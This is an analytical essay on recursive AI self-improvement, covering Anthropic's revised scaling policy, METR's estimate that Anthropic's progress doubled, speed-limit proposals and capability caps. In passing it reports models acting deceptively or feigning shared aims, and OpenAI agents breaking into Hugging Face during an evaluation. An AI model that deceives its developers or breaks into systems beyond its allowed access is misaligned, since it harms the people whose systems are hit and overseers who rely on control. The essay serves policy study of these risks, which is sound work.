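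Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Outside review is required only if a model has passed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report.

Two conditions for delay remain, and both apply only to models that meet the research threshold:

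- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

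Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. It later clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

### Measurement, competition and politics

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: its tests could not settle whether models were dangerous, its rivals would keep developing AI if it stopped, and governments had not stepped in. Only the first bears on whether the trend framing is right.

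Anthropic spent at least nine months unable to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological ability. If the ability had arrived in one jump, Anthropic would have seen a model clearly below the threshold and then one clearly above it. We would expect a long period of doubt if the ability grew gradually and the test was imprecise. For example, if a test can place a model only within a range ten points wide and models gain 14 points a year, the doubt will last more than eight months. Anthropic's experience therefore supports the assumption that abilities grow gradually, but undermines the assumption that the available tests track the danger closely enough to show when a model has crossed a threshold.

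In May 2025 Anthropic responded to doubt about whether a model was dangerous by installing the safeguards early. Doing the same at higher levels was harder. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Treating a doubtful model as dangerous might therefore mean stopping for years. Even a perfect test would not have solved this problem, because it would only have shown Anthropic when to stop while its competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy document that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake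 it, has not yet arisen.

Competition can also make the measurements worse. Williams and Freund note that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has an incentive not to declare that it has reached one. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, felt this pressure strongly inside Anthropic, though he does not think it led the company to unreasonable decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the ambiguity came from the science and how much from the company's incentive to avoid a clear answer.

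The ambiguity partly explains the political failure. Anthropic had planned to take its evidence to governments and other companies when a model reached an important threshold, but inconclusive results made a weak case for costly rules. Anthropic also blames a shift in American politics towards competitiveness and growth, which better tests might not have changed. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the competitive problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

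### Broken promises or a better policy

Mowshowitz mainly objects that people relied on the old commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some assured him that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He adds that Anthropic's promises helped make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agrees that the company and its staff made the early commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be.

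Anthropic had not yet declared any model to be at level 4 when it changed the policy, so no commitment had forced it to stop. But it wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels because it doubted that it could meet their requirements alone. Critics who say that it abandoned its commitments just as they began to bind are therefore right that the prospect of a binding commitment drove the change. They disagree about what should have followed. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that it should still answer for breaking its word.

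Karnofsky defends the revision on its merits. He says the level 3 goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, and that it led many teams to cooperate on classifiers they would otherwise have neglected. The level 4 goals, he says, were too remote to create much urgency. He also thinks that a company that stops alone, when it can neither rule out a danger nor demonstrate it, will look alarmist and encourage its rivals. A pause by one company might still be right one day, but he doubts that anyone can say in advance when. Karnofsky has thus lost confidence in predicting the right response, which is different from predicting what models will be able to do.

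Mowshowitz doubts that public goals will exert much pressure without the threat of having to stop. Anthropic completed the jailbreak goal almost three months early, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, but it is weak because Anthropic chose a goal it was already moderately confident of reaching and judged the result itself. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

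### Tripwires already passed

Some critics apply the if-then logic to the past. They propose that companies act as though they had signed the commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. Such a person might well have demanded a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. These critics argue that companies should now stop development until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They consider a system that looks potentially dangerous reason enough to stop, whether or not it met the imagined condition exactly.

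Hindsight weakens this argument, because its supporters choose the tripwires after learning which ones models would cross. A tripwire set in 2020 might also have been badly placed, if the behaviour first appeared in models too weak to do serious harm. The argument is more convincing as an account of how standards can drift. Chris Painter of METR warned *Time* of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

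Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are a fairer test, because the company wrote them in advance. The 2025 version called for at least enough security to prevent theft by states if AI progress accelerated dramatically. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the current version of this threshold. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of existing models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

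The definition has changed since 2025, so a model could meet one version and not the other, but the consequences of meeting it have changed more. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt the stronger security, pause, or invoke its escape clause. Under the new one, it has to pursue its own plans, and must delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither condition is likely to hold while Anthropic and OpenAI keep overtaking each other. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models later that month, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), but at its own discretion.

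## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration is met if Anthropic sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automation is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic therefore has to measure the process of recursive self-improvement as well as the finished model. In this process, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next.

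A catastrophe from this process would resemble a dragon king, because a feedback loop would have produced it and someone measuring the loop might see it coming. Anthropic doesn't use the term, and the label is an inference from the second part of the threshold. A policy that relies on monitoring the loop works only if the feedback can be measured before it becomes fast and the people who could respond see the measurements.

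### The arithmetic of the loop

A one-line model shows why capability scores alone give poor warning:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^m$$

Here $A$ is capability, $k$ sets the general pace, and $m$ is how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. At $m = 1$, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. The cracking in Sornette's rock samples follows a curve of the same shape. No real system reaches infinity, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, must limit growth by that date.

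Suppose $k$ is 0.7 a year and $A$ starts at 1. With $m = 1$, the solution is $A = e^{0.7t}$. With $m = 1.5$, it is $A = 1/(1 - 0.35t)^2$, which diverges after 2.86 years. The table also includes a weaker loop, with $m = 0.5$.

| Time | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 1 year | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.37 |
| 2 years | 2.89 | 4.06 | 11.1 |
| 2.5 years | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |

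After six months, the exponential and explosive curves are less than 4% apart, a gap that would be easy to miss on a benchmark index. If index points track the logarithm of $A$ and the exponential curve gains 14 points a year, the two curves differ by 0.7 points after six months and by about 3 after a year. The difference reaches 20 points after two years, only ten months before the explosive curve goes to infinity.

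The growth rate is more informative than the level, though it too needs interpreting. When $m$ is above 1 and capability is growing at a proportional rate $g$, the time left before the singularity is

$$\frac{1}{(m-1)\,g}$$

In the example with $m = 1.5$, the growth rate doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 after 17 months, and the singularity is another 17 months away. But an observer who knows only that the rate has reached 1.4 can't work out the remaining time. It is about seven years if $m$ is 1.1 and less than nine months if $m$ is 2. If $m$ is 1 and the rate doubled because a single improvement raised $k$, the singularity never comes. The observer also needs to know why progress sped up, which is the argument for measuring the mechanism.

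### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The value of $m$ depends on how research works. If AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to $A$, and each unit of research raises capability by a fixed percentage, then the percentage growth rate is proportional to $A$, so $m$ is 2.

The need for computing power to test ideas lowers $m$. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, doubling labour raises output by only 41%, and $m$ falls to 1.5. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, which lowers $m$ further. If the percentage gain from a unit of research is inversely proportional to the square root of $A$, $m$ falls to 1. If this effect were any stronger, $m$ would fall below 1, and percentage growth would slow even though AI was doing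 all the research.

Forethought, a research organisation, examined this balance in a 2025 economic model. Forethought argues that soon after AI systems can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress could be especially rapid because better software doesn't require new factories. It would keep accelerating only if the feedback outweighed the forces against it.

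Bottlenecks also arise inside an organisation. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI's role in the company's work up to May 2026, describes two such limits. Staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, and they had far more new ideas than they could pursue.

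### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of AI's effect on its own development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

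METR based its main public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models that Anthropic never released. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including the internal models mattered because, as Mowshowitz observes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the underlying pace had not changed.

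The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the later rise.

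Most of the team supported the overall estimate of a doubling, which applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. They drew on the index and other internal evidence. The case for some acceleration is fairly strong, since even METR's lowest figure is above 1, but the case for a doubling depends much more on evidence that isn't public.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no agreed view. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's guess into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which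 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress associated with the same group.

These forecasters now expect that an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the equation, both forecasts require the loop to keep strengthening as well as a high growth rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The unreleased models also made a lasting change of trend look more plausible than a single jump.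 But one year of faster growth is too short a record to determine $m$, especially when hiring was changing $k$ at the same time.

### Four signs inside a company

A company can look directly for this feedback loop by tracking how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share can approach 100% without speeding up progress much, since the remaining human work may be the bottleneck. Some of the code also doesn't replace human work, because staff would never have written it. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes for a class of errors that Claude shipped in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years.

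Researcher speed-up is closer to what matters, but people estimate it badly. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that this much code implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). This is a personal view that some colleagues reject. In March, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. By October, staff in informal polls on the company's chat system put their speed-up at about twelvefold.

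Experiments give reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026) found that AI tools in early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks. In a later study, the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and the study may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most. In a separate survey of the value people get from AI, METR (2026) got the lowest estimates from its own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains.

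Cotra checks the self-reports against the capability index by estimating how much research labour would have to speed up for overall progress to double. A model's capability depends on training compute and how efficiently researchers use it. If the two contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If efficiency contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Research labour is only one input to efficiency, so under the square-root rule the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easiest ideas are gone.

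This is surprisingly close to the twelve that staff reported, but Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed weights, and METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar calculation in the other direction and estimated that labour four times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 1.75 times. Redwood thought it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic had reached that point.

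The computing power needed for a given result shows whether faster research is producing better methods. After each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. As Anthropic acknowledges, the absolute figures are weak evidence about real training because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Results on small models may also fail to carry over to larger ones. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

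The best indication of how close AI development is to running without people may be how much human steering it still needs. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged the answers. It preferred the best model's choice to the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% by April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% does not show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong.

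### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

A month before METR published its assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved in them.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

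The two statements do not necessarily conflict. The October report accompanied Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the whole series, which ended on 18 November. AI could also be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and its models would improve at a steady rate even as the feedback loop grew stronger. The absence of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that there is no feedback, although it suggests that the feedback had not yet outweighed whatever was slowing progress.

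Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also simply differ, but METR has not published an equivalent study of Google. To compare the two, a regulator would need both companies to measure progress in the same way, from the same starting date, and to include unreleased models. Kavukcuoglu's remark came without figures, so it is weak evidence against the October finding, but it is a reason to repeat the assessment.

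### Who gets to see the evidence

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR relies on donations and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions.

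It is hard to tell whether these pressures would raise or lower the estimate. A company about to sell shares might welcome a finding that its products are improving twice as fast, but this company also had a safety threshold at almost exactly that figure and a reason to stay below it. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, which partly addresses the concern about influence, but only other researchers with the same data could check whether it judged well.

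Redaction is the more serious problem. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to estimate $m$, so the public learned that growth had sped up but not whether it was likely to keep speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Full publication might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain.

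The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance by itself, but readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

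A company could therefore see a dangerous acceleration that comes as a black swan to everyone else. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that was. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. More people would then get the warning, and competitors would not learn the details as long as Congress kept them secret.

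Measurement has at least corrected some expectations. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. In its review of an earlier assessment, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument ignored how much research might speed up before AI could fully automate it.

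### Sudden jumps near a critical point

The equation describes a loop that strengthens smoothly, but feedback can also produce abrupt jumps. Suppose that each advance in AI research leads, on average, to $n$ further advances, each of which leads to $n$ more. If $n$ is below 1, the chain dies out after a total of

$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

advances. One new idea then produces two advances in all when $n$ is 0.5, ten when $n$ is 0.9 and a hundred when $n$ is 0.99. At $n = 1$ the sum has no limit, and the process can sustain itself. Near this critical point, a modest improvement in AI assistance can have a very large effect. An increase in $n$ from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than half an advance to the total, whereas the same increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety.

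A company would have to measure $n$ very precisely to get useful warning from this model. If it knew only that $n$ was between 0.85 and 0.95, the total could be anything from about seven to twenty, and a single new AI model might raise $n$ above 1 between two assessments.

Nobody appears to have tested Sornette and Ouillon's signs of an approaching transition, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, on AI development. It isn't clear what would count as a disturbance or a recovery in a research company, and there are few data. Anthropic's trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6 used only eight models. Scientists can break many rock samples and compare the recordings, but AI development has happened only once, and there is no past transition to self-sustaining progress that could be used to calibrate the signs.

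## Speed limits on using AI to build stronger AI

A company may be able to slow a feedback loop even if it cannot measure the loop precisely. In two essays in the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed doing this mainly through a speed limit, a rule that restricts how quickly a company may use a new model to develop stronger ones.

### Why Amodei wants more time

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could hijack computers across the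 internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to solve. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

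Amodei (2026) sets out the view of risk behind such limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Amodei holds that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. That work takes time, so a slower pace can lower the risk. Amodei contrasts this with the view of some people who pictured building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which a delay would postpone but not change.

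Amodei doesn't use the term "dragon king", but the speed limit fits that framing because it is meant to weaken an amplifying mechanism before it produces a catastrophe. Amodei compares the speed limit to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. The comparison is slightly inexact, because a control rod absorbs neutrons so that each splitting atom causes fewer others to split, while a waiting period mainly lengthens the time between advances.

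How much a speed limit helps depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If so, a few extra months would barely change the risk, even if every company kept to the limit.

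### The five principles and Anthropic's two experiments

Amodei wants a law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
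3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to improve later ones.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or release of models without matching gains in safety and security, as Parekh (2026) summarises the principle in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

Only the fourth measure acts directly on the loop of using AI to build stronger AI. The fifth is an if-then rule, so the package combines the dragon-king and trend framings.

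Companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei does not want to ban that. At the other extreme, models would build their own successors, which would build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei proposes drawing a line between the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models.

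Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety and security work but not for capabilities research. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work is not satisfactory by January. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

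### How much time the wait buys

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simple estimate that assumes six more generations of models will pass after self-improvement takes off and before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

These figures are upper limits for six generations, because Häggström assumes that no progress at all happens during a wait. In practice researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did, then in a wait of $L$ days they complete what would have taken $L/s$ days with the new one. As long as the wait is shorter than the time needed to develop the next model, each generation is late by only

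$$L\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old | Delay over six generations, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1.2 | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 1.5 | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 2 | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Old model useless (Häggström) | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

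The delay grows as the feedback loop from using AI to build stronger AI strengthens. This is useful because nobody has to measure the loop or predict when it will speed up. A company whose research gains little from AI loses almost nothing by waiting.

A wait also changes the shape of runaway growth. Take the explosive example of the feedback equation, with $m = 1.5$, in which capability would reach infinity after 2.86 years. If researchers may use only models that are at least $L$ old, the equation becomes

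$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A(t)\sqrt{A(t-L)}$$

With a 60-day wait from the start, capability reaches 64 about 107 days later than before. It never reaches infinity at a finite date, because the growth rate at any moment depends on a model that already existed 60 days earlier. But growth keeps accelerating, and the explosion is only somewhat slower. Capability is about 84 at 2.86 years and has passed 2,000 five months later.

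The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model of how progress accelerates as AI takes over AI research. Its forecasters run the model with and without a policy and compare the dates at which AI reaches milestones. Lifland gives median delays for two of these milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

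| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Later milestones are delayed further because all the research leading up to them used slightly older models. Lifland stresses that the distributions behind the medians are wide. He also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

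In the same model, Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving methods with their existing AI models, and the next run can use what they discover. The delay also happens once, and early, whereas the 14-day wait applies to each improvement throughout the period of fastest growth. By the formula above, losing two or three days out of 42 means that the delayed AI model would have made research only 5 to 8% faster.

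None of these delays comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, since the delay per day of waiting shrinks as the wait lengthens. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a six-month lag as a stopgap. Another option in the paper is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

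### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters can reply that even a short delay helps. Amodei, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), concedes that 14 days is short but argues that it prevents the "tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. People get some time to study each model before it contributes to another. Reece, a software developer, thinks this would limit the recursive part of self-improvement while leaving AI available as a tool. Lifland, who would prefer a pause, calls the 14-day trial non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique.

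How companies use the time may also matter more than how much time they gain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with a cap on how much service customers can lose. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger at full speed is lower. The best rule that also cuts capability research reduces the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Almost all the benefit in the model comes from the extra safety research rather than from slower progress. This result supports the exemption for safety work and Anthropic's transfer of staff, but it depends on an assumed link between safety research and risk that nobody has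 measured.

### Tools for slowing down, and limits on level

Amodei's essays followed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026).

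Such tools help only if somebody recognises the danger in time to use them. A standing wait does not depend on anyone recognising danger, because it begins whenever a company trains a sufficiently advanced model. The letter also does not specify the right speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

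In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They fear that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

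This limits how capable AI can become, but lets a company reach that limit as fast as it can. A speed limit would allow any level of ability eventually. The two can support each other, because a capability threshold protects people only if models approach it slowly enough for someone to notice and respond.

Altman and Brockman would measure the level by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal includes no figure for the first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. As with other general scores, a model could also become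 much harder to monitor with little change in its perplexity.

Westover doubts that such thresholds can work yet. Relying on them is like planning to brake close to a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure. A fixed wait demands less of auditors because it applies whether or not they can agree on the risk.

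### Dangers that need no loop

A speed limit does little if the dangerous step doesn't depend on AI-driven research. A company might reach that step by training on far more computing power, using methods that human researchers devised. The first row of the table above applies in that case, and the wait provides no extra time. A speed limit also doesn't stop a thief from stealing a finished model, or the model from misbehaving in safety tests during the wait. The Hugging Face break-in, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, began in a cybersecurity evaluation and did not require a model to improve its successor. Amodei's plan relies on the other four principles to address such dangers, and mostly on tests.

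Sceptics doubt that using AI to build stronger AI creates much of a feedback loop. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that the growing share of code written by AI shows a helpful technology and not "a great leap". If Giansiracusa is right, waiting to use the newest model in research would give little protection, but it would also slow research very little because the model would add little to it. This is a good argument for the rule, but a weaker one for expensive measures such as stopping a training run.

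Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives a reason to slow down even if the feedback loop is weak. AI-assisted research could outpace institutions without anything like an intelligence explosion, for example if passing a law takes longer than developing a new model. But this argument supports limiting progress from every source, which is broader than delaying the use of new models for AI research.

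### Checking that a company has waited

Enforcing the rule means showing that staff did not use a model for a certain purpose, which is harder than showing that they ran a test. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights. Nobody could then use that version inside the company, except for safety testing, for a fixed number of days. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults, such as those that appear only in swarms or over long tasks, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

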